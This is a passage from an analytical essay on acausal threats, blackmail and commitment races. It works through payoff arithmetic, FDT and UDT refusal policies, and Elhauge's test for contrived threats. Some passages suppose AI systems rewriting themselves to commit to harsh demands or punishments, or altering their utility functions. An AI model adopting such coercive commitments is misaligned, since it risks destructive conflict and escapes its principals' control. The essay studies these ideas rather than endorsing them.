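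Alice gains only from people who wouldn't have done what she wants without a threat. If a fraction u would have done it anyway, c must exceed 1/3 + 2u/3 for her to come out ahead. If 40% would have done it anyway, for example, she breaks even when 60% comply. So threatening people who already support a cause is a poor way to get more support.

The same arithmetic shows how Gauthier's later view differs from UDT. Suppose pressing the button costs Alice everything she has, $10,000, and she has only one target, who is 99% likely to comply. Before she makes the threat, its expected value is 0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 10,000 = $890. An updateless Alice adopts the policy and ruins herself if the target refuses. Under Gauthier's later view, she would not press the button after a refusal, so she can't sincerely make the threat. She is therefore less frightening than an updateless agent, but she avoids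 the risk of ruin.

### What makes a target comply?

Bob has to compare two risks. Let r be the chance that Alice harms him if he refuses, and s the chance that she harms him if he complies. If his balance can go below zero, the button costs him $10,000 in either case. Refusing costs him 10,000r on average and complying costs him 1,000 + 10,000s, so complying pays only when

r − s > 0.1.

Bob can learn very little from the size of r alone. If Alice harms everyone who refuses but also harms 95% of those who comply, the gap is 0.05 and Bob should keep his money, even though refusing guarantees that he is harmed.

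Errors in prediction narrow this gap. An acausal threatener usually has to infer whether the target complied. If Alice infers this correctly with probability q, whatever Bob does, then r = q and s = 1 − q, and the gap is 2q − 1. Complying pays if q is above 0.55. That is a low bar, but it assumes that Bob is certain Alice exists and has this policy. If he gives that a probability e, the condition becomes

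e × (2q − 1) > 0.1.

At e = 0.2, Alice's accuracy has to exceed 75%. At e = 0.1 or less, even perfect accuracy isn't enough.

Alice's own costs hardly change. At 90% accuracy, she spends an average of $50 on each person who complies and $450 on each person who refuses, so she needs about 32% of her targets to comply instead of 33%. Her mistakes hurt her because they give people less reason to comply. Pretended compliance has the same effect, because if Bob can secretly work against what she wants while appearing to do it, she may spare him, and r falls.

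A threatener can try to make up for doubt by threatening something worse. If the harm were $1,000,000, a gap of 0.001 between r and s would be enough. This is why unlikely threats can still worry people when the harm is extreme. A worse threat doesn't help if the threatener can't tell who complied, because then r equals s and no amount of harm gives the target a reason to pay.

### Targets who refuse, and targets who never hear

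Some people refuse on principle, however large the threatened harm. Alice's policy loses money if more than two thirds of her targets refuse, or if each target refuses more than two thirds of the time. Gauthier suspects that threats might be altogether irrational in a world of fully rational people, since the rational response could be a policy of resisting threats.

Alice can reduce her losses by not threatening people she recognizes as refusers. Suppose that only 10% of people would pay, and that she identifies both payers and refusers correctly 90% of the time. Out of every hundred people, she threatens nine who will pay and nine who won't. Half of her threats succeed, so the policy makes money. At 80% accuracy, she would threaten eight who pay and eighteen who don't, and the policy would lose money. A threatener can therefore profit even when few people would pay, but if she judges character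 badly, she will harm many people who were never going to pay. Parfit describes the worst result, on a desert island where one person always carries out threats and the other always ignores them. In a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up over a coconut, the second ignores the threat, and both die.

Unlike a shopkeeper facing a racketeer, the target of an acausal threat has to work out for itself that the threatener exists, what it demands and what it will do to those who refuse. If 40% of Alice's targets manage this and 80% of those comply, total compliance is 32%, which is slightly too low to make the threat worthwhile. The targets must also be able to tell a real policy from a bluff. If they can't, the threatener gets the same compliance whether or not it punishes anyone, so it has no reason to carry out the punishment, as Yudkowsky has pointed out about Roko's argument.

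If Alice spared everyone who failed to infer her policy, 80% of the people she holds to it would comply, and it would pay well. But a target who suspects this has a reason to stop thinking about her. Baumann notes that it can matter in extortion whether one side can force the other to receive a message. Someone who shouts through a letterbox can do this, but an acausal threatener depends on the target to do the reasoning. Alice could also punish people who deliberately avoid thinking about her, but that would influence only those who had already thought far enough to infer this rule. Punishing anyone who stopped earlier would waste $500.

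Schelling described, and Parfit retells, a more drastic way for a target to protect itself from threats. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, knows that threats are now pointless. The man may beat his children and burn his manuscripts before the drug wears off. Not thinking about a distant threatener does much less harm, but an agent that refuses to model distant minds also gives up any chance of trading with them.

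### Threats that come back to the threatener

An agent that reasons its way to a policy of extortion has some evidence that similar agents are doing the same. Suppose everyone in a population adopts Alice's policy, and each person is as likely to be a threatener as a target. Each time a target complies, $1,000 moves from the target to the threatener, so the average person gains nothing. Each refusal destroys $10,500. Anyone who doesn't yet know their role can therefore expect to lose money under the policy, or at best to break even if nobody ever refuses.

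The correlation needn't be perfect for this to matter. If 60% of her targets comply, Alice gains $400 for each person she threatens. But if she pays whenever someone threatens her in the same way, her policy loses money when each threat she makes comes with more than 0.4 extra threats against her, on average. She can ignore this if she is sure she will always be the stronger party and she reasons from what she now knows. Baumann suggests that an updateless Alice might still refrain, because before she knew her position she was as likely to be a victim as a threatener. She would be giving up money for a situation that never arose, as in counterfactual mugging. This argument depends on a strong correlation between threateners, and an unusually powerful agent may doubt that weaker ones reason as it does.

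Threats also drive away trading partners. If Alice could have gained T from an honest deal with each target, the threat earns her more only when 1,500c − 500 is greater than T. At T = $500, more than two thirds of her targets have to comply. At T = $1,000, she would do at least as well by trading even if everyone gave in. People who were never her targets may avoid her too. Baumann allows that ruthlessness sometimes earns respect, as in the mafia, but expects it to count against the threatener in most cases. An ordinary extorter can hide his threats from his business partners, but this is harder in acausal trade, where partners infer what kind of agent Alice is the same way her victims do.

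A target may also be able to hit back. Baumann gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs him $1,000. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. The share of targets who must comply, assuming they all have such a button, rises from a third to

2,500 / (1,000 + 2,500) ≈ 71%.

If Alice thinks that each of them would press it only half the time, her expected cost is $1,500 and she needs 60%.

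The paradox of deterrence applies to Bob as well. Once Alice has ruined him, pressing his button costs him another $1,000 and gets him nothing. Because he now stands to lose $11,000, a slightly smaller gap between r and s, about 0.09, is enough to make paying worthwhile. Baumann thinks that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, but warns that preparing to retaliate can look like preparing to attack and can worsen a conflict. The distance that prevents contact often rules out a counterthreat anyway, since a target who lives centuries before the threatener has no way to retaliate.

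Others may be able to retaliate on the target's behalf. Suppose Alice's button takes $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob. She approaches them separately, demands $100 from each, and spends $50 to punish a refusal. If they don't cooperate with each other, she can deal with them one at a time. If all ten have agreed to do her $200 of damage each whenever she harms one of them, punishing a single refusal costs her $2,050, and she needs more than 95% of them to comply to make a profit.

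Such coalitions are hard to organize, because everyone benefits from the protection and would rather let others provide it. They also protect some agents better than others. If a threat would damage something that many powerful agents value, they all have a reason to respond. An agent with unusual values may have no allies, unless others object to extortion itself.

### When several threateners want different things

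Alice may have rivals. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent exists who will harm him if he doesn't help with a project, and a 25% chance that another exists who will harm him equally if he does. Suppose also that both would correctly judge whether he helped. The gap between r and s is then only 0.05, so he should keep his money and ignore them both. The second agent needn't have made any threat yet, as long as Bob finds it nearly as plausible as the first. This is the problem of rival gods again, and it is especially serious for threats that rest on guesses about unknown minds, because it is easy to imagine a mind that wants the opposite.

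Rival threateners undermine each other even when their demands are compatible. If ten people each demand $1,000 and any one of them can destroy all of Bob's money, paying them all costs him the full $10,000. Paying only nine doesn't help, because the tenth will ruin him. Threateners might try to outdo each other by threatening increasingly severe harm, but Baumann doubts this works well, since each new demand makes a general policy of refusal more attractive.

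### Where retaliation works

Retaliation nevertheless supports much cooperation. Criminal law threatens people with punishments that cost the state more than they bring in, and most people are better off for it. The state publishes its demands, so hardly anyone has to infer them. Courts spend time and money on telling the guilty from the innocent, which keeps r well above s. Usually only one state makes law in a given place, so a citizen rarely faces a rival threat for obeying. Punishment also does some good after the crime, since it can keep an offender off the streets and show potential offenders that the state carries out its threats. The paradox doesn't arise when retaliating serves a purpose of its own, and in any case the state pays police and judges to do it.

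Nuclear deterrence comes closer to the paradox. It relies on a second strike, a counterattack with weapons that survive the enemy's first blow. A standard condition for success, given in Wikipedia's article *Deterrence theory*, is that the probability of retaliation times the harm it would do to the attacker must exceed the probability that the attack succeeds times its benefit. If an attack has a 50% chance of gaining something worth 10, and retaliation would do the attacker 100 in harm, a retaliation probability above 5% is enough. Deterrence can therefore work even when it is quite doubtful that the defender intends to retaliate. Lewis lists fear of uncontrolled rage, automatic retaliation and simple uncertainty among the ways to deter without a firm intention. He considers the philosophers' paradox irrelevant to the deterrence that the United States practised.

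It also helps that each nuclear power knows who the others are and can satisfy them all at once by not attacking. But the historical evidence is disputed. Zagare considers classical deterrence theory logically inconsistent, because its proponents assume that leaders are rational and then advise them to seem irrational. He notes that theorists who share its assumptions disagree about whether spreading nuclear weapons would make the world safer. *Reconciling rationality with deterrence* argues that the theory is also empirically inaccurate.

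Tit for tat can deter defection without an irrational player or any doubt about a player's intentions. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a player facing tit for tat might defect every time or alternate between defecting and cooperating. Neither strategy does better than always cooperating if each round has more than a 50% chance of being followed by another. Retaliation in one round changes what the other player can expect in the next, so it has a causal effect on someone who is still deciding what to do. Two agents who never meet have no next round, so an acausal threatener can gain by retaliating only through targets who predicted that it would.

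## Should the target of an inferred threat give in?

A target can make threats against it unprofitable by refusing to comply. Governments use this argument when they refuse to pay ransoms. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of the United States, which has a public policy of never meeting terrorists' ransom demands. Paying for one hostage encourages people to take others, so a government that gives in can lose much more than the ransom. If it has announced its policy, it would also lose credibility by paying, which makes its refusal easier to believe.

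That argument is causal, since refusing now influences future kidnappers. The target of an acausal threat may never face another one, and perhaps nobody will find out how it responded. Its reason to refuse has to come from the threatener's prediction of its response. If threateners only threaten agents they expect to comply, they won't threaten an agent that predictably refuses.

### A letter that only payers receive

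Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case they call mechanical blackmail, taken from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that, once started, can't be stopped and will publish the information unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving her letter. She predicts perfectly, and the agent has now received the letter.

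An agent using CDT or EDT compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. The blackmailer sent the letter because she could foresee this. Either agent would have paid beforehand for a way to bind itself to refuse. An agent using FDT compares the possible outputs of its decision procedure. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer sends the letter and the agent loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", she never sends it and the agent loses nothing. So the agent refuses, even after receiving the letter, just as it leaves the $1,000 behind when it can see that both of Newcomb's boxes are full.

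Now suppose the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. A policy of paying still costs $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 times her error rate. If she errs 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, and the agent refuses although it knows that she has made her mistake this time and that it is about to lose a million. Above 0.1%, it pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011% as a rate at which it would pay, presumably a slip for 0.11%.)

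The same comparison works for other threats. Let D be the demand and L the harm, and suppose that a payer receives the threat with probability a and a refuser with probability e. Refusing is the better policy when eL is less than aD, or

a / e > L / D.

In mechanical blackmail, refusing is the better policy only if payers are more than a thousand times as likely as refusers to get the letter. For Bob, who can pay Alice $1,000 to save $10,000, the threshold is ten times.

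An acausal threat is never communicated, so the target has to infer it. A target that complies is acting on suspicion, whether or not the threatener exists, so it has even less reason to give in than the target of a communicated threat.

### Once the threat has been made

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks it would be insane to refuse. In his version of the case, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter future blackmail. Schwarz says you should pay because, although you might have avoided blackmail by being a different sort of person, you are already being blackmailed.

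He also finds the method odd. We normally judge an act by what would happen if someone did it, but under FDT, the value of refusing comes almost entirely from situations in which no letter arrives and there is nothing to refuse.

One commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out that a refuser can't receive the letter if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, so that outcome shouldn't count against FDT. This is correct, but Schwarz had specified a fallible blackmailer. Another commenter argued that an agent using FDT would pay a fallible blackmailer if she asked for little enough. By the ratio above, if ruin would cost the agent $1,000,000 and payers always get the letter, the agent refuses to pay $1 only if fewer than one refuser in a million gets it too. Hardly any real blackmailer is that accurate, so in practice the agent would pay. Schwarz answered that a blackmailer reliable enough to make the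 agent refuse is still possible, and he thinks refusing her would also be wrong.

A third reply is that the person holding the letter shouldn't assume they are real. They may be only a hypothetical person whom the blackmailer imagines when making her prediction, and they probably are if they refuse. Schwarz says he is sure that he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. His answer is less convincing if the blackmailer predicts by running a detailed simulation, because the simulated agent would be just as sure. But even a simulation doesn't give an agent using CDT enough reason to refuse. Suppose the agent thinks it has an even chance of being the simulation and cares only about the real agent's money. Refusing saves the real agent $1,000 if the agent deciding is simulated, but loses an extra $999,000 if it is real. So the agent pays, unless it already treats the two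 decisions as one.

The remaining disagreement is about how to measure success. Schwarz grants that selfish agents using FDT often do better on average than selfish agents using CDT, since they get blackmailed less. But he would rather compare how agents do when they face the same choice, however they came to face it. By that measure, the agent that pays the blackmailer does far better. Defenders of FDT also count the cases where no blackmail letter was sent because the agent wouldn't have paid. Schwarz doesn't think either side can prove its case from neutral premises.

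Schwarz accepts that someone designing an agent should consider which situations its dispositions will get it into. An acausal threatener responds to those dispositions, so Schwarz and his critics could agree on building an agent that refuses and still disagree about whether it chooses rationally when a letter arrives by mistake. He adds that the best design depends on the environment. Building an agent to refuse is a bad idea if the people around it will harm it whether or not it pays.

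### Pride instead of a new decision theory

Schwarz suggests that the designer could leave CDT alone and change what the agent wants. If the agent would rather see both itself and the blackmailer ruined than submit, refusing satisfies its preferences, and a blackmailer who knows this will choose another target. He thinks evolution may have protected people from exploitation in this way. MacIntosh proposed a similar change for the threatener, who can make its retaliation rational by coming to want revenge.

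One commenter objected that giving an agent pride blurs the line between its goals and its strategy for reaching them. A proud agent is also ruined by refusing an indiscriminate blackmailer, even though refusing won't deter the threat. An agent using FDT would instead give in once the blackmailer's error rate is high enough.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an advanced AI that protects itself in this way, by publicly changing its utility function so that giving in to blackmail becomes very bad for it. But the AI might still want to bribe some of its enemies to become allies, and it is not easy to define blackmail so that it covers payments made under threat but not these bribes.

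A different approach is to make threats less harmful. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) study agents with an extra goal that diverts threats from what their owner cares about. For example, the owner might make the agent care about preventing money from being burned. Someone can then pressure the agent by threatening to burn money, and carrying out the threat would harm the owner much less. The agent still has to decide whether to give in.

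### Giving in some of the time

A target that always refuses does badly if it is threatened anyway. A compromise is to give in at random, often enough to limit the damage but too rarely for the threatener to profit. This is easiest to see in the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a responder part of $10. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

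Suppose $5 each is fair. A proposer who knows that the responder will accept anything will make tiny offers. If the responder instead rejects everything below $5, the same proposer will make fair offers, but the responder will get nothing from a proposer who is stubborn or has a different idea of fairness.

Yudkowsky proposes accepting an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer would do better by offering a fair split. If the proposer wants to keep $6 of the $10, the responder accepts with probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, the amount a fair offer would bring. A simpler rule is to accept with probability proportional to the offer, so that an offer of $4 has a 40% chance of acceptance. The fair split is also the proposer's best choice under that rule. The table leaves out the small reduction in probability that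 makes unfair offers worse for the proposer than fair ones under Yudkowsky's rule.

| Offer | Yudkowsky's rule: chance of accepting | Proposer's and responder's average | Proportional rule: chance of accepting | Proposer's and responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00, $5.00 | 50% | $2.50, $2.50 |
| $4 | 83% | $5.00, $3.33 | 40% | $2.40, $1.60 |
| $1 | 56% | $5.00, $0.56 | 10% | $0.90, $0.10 |

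The proportional rule wastes a lot of money because the responder rejects even a fair offer half the time. Yudkowsky's rule wastes nothing on fair offers and only a sixth of the money when the two sides disagree by a dollar. But under his rule, a proposer who asks for $9 expects nearly as much as one who asks for $5, so if the responder slightly misjudges what the proposer stands to gain, the proposer may do better by asking for more than a fair share. The responder can guard against this by lowering the chance of acceptance a little further as offers get worse.

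Another problem arises if a proposer can make a second offer after a rejection. The proposer might first ask to keep $9, which succeeds about five times in nine, and otherwise settle for $5, averaging about $7.20. To prevent this, the responder would have to reject some improved offers, including those from proposers who had an honest reason to reconsider. Parties who never make contact avoid this problem because they can't haggle.

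Bob can treat Alice's threat in the same way. Her threats make a profit only if more than a third of them succeed, so he can pay just under a third of the time and still give her no reason to threaten him. If she does it anyway, he expects to lose about

⅓ × 1,000 + ⅔ × 10,000 = $7,000.

The target would lose $10,000 by refusing Alice's threat and $1,000 by paying. The mixed policy is therefore better than always paying only if it makes Alice less than one seventh as likely to threaten him.

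Giving in at random works much better when the threat would be expensive to carry out. The blackmailer with the program gains $1,000 if the agent pays and loses $1,000,000 if it doesn't. The agent could pay 99.9% of the time and she still wouldn't expect a profit, provided she can't predict the outcome of its random choice. If the letter arrived anyway, the agent would expect to lose only about $2,000. But if Alice's button cost her $10 to press instead of $500, Bob could pay less than 1% of the time, and his expected loss would be about $9,900. Giving in at random is nearly the same as refusing when the threatener is so powerful that it loses almost nothing by harming the target.

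Bob also has to know how much Alice loses by threatening him. People who favour the mixed policy say that a target that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs should not give in at all. Most targets of acausal threats are in that position, since they have only a rough idea of who might be threatening them.

### When is a demand a threat?

A policy of refusing threats is useless without a way to recognize them. Someone who applied it to every demand that came with a penalty for refusing would stop paying the mortgage and lose the house. The lender repossesses houses to get its money back and would do so even if it couldn't warn borrowers first, so refusing to pay doesn't make repossession any less likely.

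The legal scholar Einer Elhauge built a general test on this difference in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016). He calls a threat contrived if the threatened action would not have happened had it been impossible to make the threat. Otherwise it is an uncontrived warning. Silencing someone with a contrived threat prevents the harm, but silencing someone with a warning doesn't, and it takes away the chance of a deal that both sides would prefer.

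Elhauge applies the test to a 2012 US Supreme Court decision about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Congress had threatened to withdraw states' existing funding unless they expanded the programme. Elhauge argues that Congress liked an expanded programme best, the existing one next and no programme least. If it couldn't have made the threat, it would have kept funding the existing programme, so the threat was contrived, and the Court struck it down. If Congress had preferred no programme to the existing one, the same demand, with the same penalty and the same losses for the states, would have been a warning, because Congress would have ended the funding anyway.

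A contrived threat can be credible, because people can take on debts or commitments that leave them worse off if they back down. Elhauge still counts such a threat as contrived if they would not have taken those steps without being able to threaten anyone. Thomas Schelling instead asked whether, immediately before making the threat, the threatener would have found it worthwhile to carry out the action. On that view, someone who has already bound herself to do harm is giving a warning rather than making a threat.

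The choice of baseline matters a great deal for an agent that refuses threats. A driver should swerve to avoid a falling boulder, since his willingness to swerve doesn't make boulders more likely to fall on him. Suppose a rival driver notices that people swerve for boulders and welds his steering wheel in place, so that he can't respond to what others do either. By Schelling's baseline, he is giving a warning when he truthfully tells people that he won't turn. By Elhauge's, he is making a contrived threat, because he welded the wheel only to make others give way. An agent that refuses contrived threats would drive straight at him, provided it could tell him from a boulder.

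If the agent can't tell a welded driver from a boulder, it has to weigh the risk of swerving for a driver against the risk of hitting a boulder. Suppose it loses 1 point by swerving and 100 in a collision, and welded drivers appear only if it is known to swerve. Swerving every time is the better policy unless the agent would then meet more than 99 welded drivers for every real boulder, so below that number drivers can make it swerve by passing as boulders.

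Some agents come to resemble boulders without planning to. For example, photographers who wander around town might sometimes photograph a couple having an affair. If only those who happen to work near hotels can make a living by selling the pictures to the couples, the others will change jobs. None of the remaining photographers chose their spot in order to threaten anybody, but without the payments they would have changed jobs too.

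An agent can also send a messenger who has no power to negotiate. In a call centre, for example, the person on the phone can't change the terms, however good the customer's argument is. But the company chose to send someone who can't negotiate, so the customer shouldn't treat that person as a natural obstacle like a boulder. The customer should ask what the company would have done if it had been unable to make the demand.

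### What the robbers would have done anyway

Violence makes the default outcome harder to identify. Suppose bandits demand half of some farmers' 100 sacks of wheat and say they will otherwise take all of it by force. If the bandits would lose the equivalent of 60 sacks by fighting, an attack would still leave them 40 ahead. They would attack even if they couldn't speak to the farmers, so their demand is a warning rather than a threat. The farmers keep 50 sacks if they accept and none if they refuse. Evenly splitting the 60 sacks saved by not fighting would give the bandits 70 and leave the farmers only 30, so the farmers should accept the offer of 50.

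Now suppose that fighting would cost the bandits 120 sacks, so they would lose 20 overall by attacking and would have gone home if they couldn't threaten anyone. The same demand is now extortion, and a refuser gives them nothing. A change in one number, which the farmers can't observe, moves the fair payment from 70 sacks to zero. The bandits therefore have good reason to look as if they enjoy fighting. The farmers can't apply the rule "never give in to threats" without judging whether the bandits are bluffing about what they would have done by default.

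Sometimes people disagree about the default even when they know all the facts. Suppose a man offers to pull a drowning child out of a pond for $1,000. He is selling a rescue if he would otherwise have walked past, and practising extortion if he would have jumped in for free. Many people would call it extortion either way, because they compare his demand with what he ought to do. The philosopher Robert Nozick allowed for this view by defining a threat partly by what is morally expected and partly by what is predicted. Elhauge objects that the moral part adds only cases in which the bad outcome would have happened anyway, and that forbidding a deal in those cases makes that outcome certain. This argument is strong for a single rescue but weaker for a policy, because if rescuers can charge whatever they like, some people may stop rescuing children for free.

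An acausal threat poses a further problem for any baseline that depends on timing. Schelling's test uses the moment before the threatener speaks as its baseline, but an acausal threatener never speaks. Elhauge wrote about contracts and constitutional law, but his question can be adapted to ask whether the agent would harm non-compliers if nobody could infer that it does. The target has to answer this about an agent it has never met, which might gain by seeming to enjoy doing harm.

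### A rule without the word "threat"

An agent that chooses policies might not need to classify demands. It could ask how many times more often it would face a demand if it were known to comply than if it were known to refuse, and compare that ratio with L/D. The lender repossesses from every defaulter, so a policy of refusing gains the borrower nothing. A blackmailer who would ruin herself by publishing has a strong reason to leave refusers alone. Whether a threat is contrived is useful evidence about the ratio, because someone who does harm only to win compliance usually wants to avoid targets who won't comply.

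The two tests can still disagree. A state may imprison some offenders mainly to deter others, which makes part of the punishment contrived. But the state doesn't exempt people who are known to ignore the law, so the ratio is about one and a citizen should obey. The ratio seems the better guide, since it directly measures what refusing is supposed to achieve.

There is no agreed method for calculating the best policy when each side chooses its policy with the other in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares can derive refusal in mechanical blackmail from FDT's formula because they stipulate that the blackmailer acts on her prediction of the agent. Without that assumption, the formula needs a graph showing how the threatener's policy depends on the target's, which FDT doesn't supply. No accepted formal version of FDT or UDT implies that agents refuse threats, or that they give in with the probabilities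 Yudkowsky recommends. A threatener could also choose a policy that ignores what the target would do, for the same reason that the target chose to refuse.

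## What happens when both sides commit first?

Bob can resolve never to pay, and Alice can resolve just as firmly to press her button on anyone who refuses. Each wants to commit to a policy and have the other adapt to it. If both commit, neither adapts, so Alice spends $500 and Bob loses $10,000. The symmetry objection to refusing threats is that any reason for a target to refuse regardless of what the threatener does is also a reason for a threatener to threaten regardless of what the target does.

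Parfit's desert island story shows how easily the other side can use the same argument for commitment. Before the quarrel over the coconut, one castaway enslaves the other by regularly threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Parfit remarks that the man with the bomb had foolishly failed to threaten that he would ignore any such change. If he had, the slave would have needed to ignore that threat too, and it is not obvious that either man could make a commitment the other couldn't counter.

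### A game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. Suppose some drivers are committed and always drive straight. The rest are responsive. They swerve when they meet a committed driver, and when two of them meet, both swerve. Each entry is the payoff to the driver named at the left of the row.

| | Other is committed | Other is responsive |
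|---|---|---|
| Committed | 0 | 4 |
| Responsive | 1 | 3 |

If a fraction p of the other agents commit, the two policies are worth:

- Commit: 4(1 − p)
- Respond: 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p

Committing has a higher expected value than responding when fewer than half of the others commit. If p is the share who commit, committing is worth 4 − 4p and responding is worth 3 − 2p. At 30%, these values are 2.8 for committing and 2.4 for responding, and at 70% they are 1.2 and 1.6.

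If agents keep switching to whichever policy does better, about half of them end up committed. Everyone then averages 2, and a quarter of meetings end in a crash. They would all get 3 if nobody committed, but then the first agent to commit would get 4.

### The race to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents in this position will try to commit as early as they can if they care only about the expected consequences of their actions, and not about how their present options came about. He calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins.

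Here, an agent commits first if it settles its policy before it has learned, or worked out, what the other has settled on. Clock time doesn't matter, so two agents who live centuries apart can still race each other to commit.

A small change to the game shows why this becomes a race. Suppose patient agents wait to see what the other does, while racers commit as soon as possible. Two patient agents get 3 each. When a racer meets a patient agent, the racer gets 4 and the patient agent gets 1. When two racers meet, the slower one usually notices the other's commitment in time and swerves, so the faster one gets 4 and the slower one gets 1, an average of 2.5. But with probability c, both commit before either finds out about the other, and both get 0. For instance, two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

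A racer who meets another racer therefore expects 2.5(1 − c). If c is below 0.6, this is more than the 1 it would get by being patient. Racing also beats patience against a patient agent, so when c is below 0.6 each agent does better by racing whatever the other does. Yet at c = 0.2, two racers expect 2 each, while two patient agents would get 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which to defect is to stop thinking too soon.

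Committing after too little thought is dangerous even for agents who only want to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily, but they use different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

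Suppose Ann and Ben have 90 sacks of grain to divide, and Ben has room for only 45. The Nash solution gives them 45 each, because that split maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann 60 and Ben 30, so that each gets two thirds of the most they could use. If Ann has committed to demanding 60 and Ben to demanding 45, their demands total 105 sacks, and each thinks the other is using commitment to take more than a fair share.

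Costly threats may be fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that people can't easily bind themselves, whereas a program can alter its own code. He tells of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily for her, she couldn't make the threat binding.

### Reasoning as if one moved first

Philosophers had noticed the crash long before anyone called it a commitment race. Edward McClennen and Gibbard (1992), who replied to him in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, both discuss a rule on which a player judges each strategy by how well it would do if the opponent had correctly foreseen it. A player who follows this rule acts as if moving first. In Chicken, a first mover gets 4 by driving straight, because the opponent's best response is to swerve, but only 1 by swerving, because the opponent's best response is then to drive straight.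 The rule therefore tells both drivers to go straight, and they crash.

McClennen blames game theory's assumption that a rational player expects the opponent to have foreseen whatever the player decides. Gibbard defends the assumption and blames a confusion between two conditionals. A driver who thinks both drivers are rational can reasonably say, "If I am going to drive straight, the other driver expects it." It doesn't follow that if he were to drive straight, the other driver would expect it and swerve.

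Gibbard compares this to a man who always adds correctly and has won prizes of $58 and $67. He can collect them only by ticking the right total on a list. He can be sure that if he is going to tick $130, the total is $130. He would still be foolish to tick $130 just because he wants that to be the total.

Gibbard's own requirement is weaker. A strategy passes if no alternative would do better against the opponent's best reply to that strategy. In this game of Chicken, both options pass. Driving straight gets 4 against a driver who swerves, while swerving would get 3. Swerving gets 1 against a driver who goes straight, while going straight would get 0. The requirement rules out the bad argument for driving straight, but it doesn't determine which option either driver should choose.

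FDT complicates Gibbard's point because it treats some of these subjunctive claims as true. If the other driver decides by running an accurate model of the agent, a different output from the agent's decision procedure would have led to a different response. But an agent has to show that the other's policy depends on its own in this way, and can't assume so because it would be convenient. This applies to a threatener and equally to a target who says, "If I refused, she would have foreseen it and left me alone."

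### Why should the other side adapt?

A popular answer to commitment races is to commit to a fair demand and to reject unfair demands with a probability that rises with their unfairness. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that this solves bargaining in general only if nearly all capable agents adopt the same policy, or if the others choose their policies in response to it.

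DiGiovanni sees no reason to be confident that others will adapt to an agent with a fair policy. That agent refuses to adapt to them to avoid being exploited, and they may reason the same way. A commenter suggested that a counterpart would lower its demand after seeing the agent's commitment to refuse high ones. DiGiovanni answered that an agent committed to a high demand can use the same argument to expect everyone else to see its commitment and accept less.

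DiGiovanni also doubts that very capable agents would all converge on the best way to bargain. Two agents who both accept FDT may still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts, so one agent's adopting a fair policy needn't imply that the other will. There may also be no single best way to bargain, since how well a method works depends on whom the agent meets. An agent that has mostly dealt with others who give in easily will have learned different lessons than one that has mostly dealt with people like Parfit's slave.

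The two sides do differ, though. A population in which everyone refuses threats and nobody makes them has no clashes, while one in which everyone threatens everyone else has many. Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic, expecting bullies to waste resources on fights and thinking others might unite against them. DiGiovanni also expects harsh demands to be the exception, since more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand, and evolution tends to favour a taste for fairness. He thinks only an agent with rather extreme values and little to lose from conflict would risk making harsh demands. But he isn't convinced that these differences are enough to remove the problem, because AI systems could have values very unlike ours, and some might think exploiting others is worth the risk of conflict.

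The stakes can also favour the threatener. Bob loses twenty times as much as Alice in a clash, so she can tolerate a much higher chance of misjudging him than he can of misjudging her. The target has the advantage against the blackmailer who would lose a million dollars by publishing and hopes to gain only a thousand. The symmetry objection therefore doesn't make refusing a mistake, but it does mean that anyone who claims refusal would have prevented a threat needs evidence about that particular threatener.

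### Does choosing a policy in advance avoid the race?

An updateless agent can work out later what it would have been best to commit to earlier, so it seems to have no need to hurry. Martín Soto argues that this doesn't settle the matter, because the agent's policy depends on the beliefs it started with. Under UDT, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything.

In the game of Chicken, an updateless agent that initially believes 30% of others commit will drive straight, because it expects 2.8 from committing and 2.4 from responding. Two agents with this belief will crash, even though neither made an error given what it initially believed. Each would have swerved if its initial estimate had been 70%.

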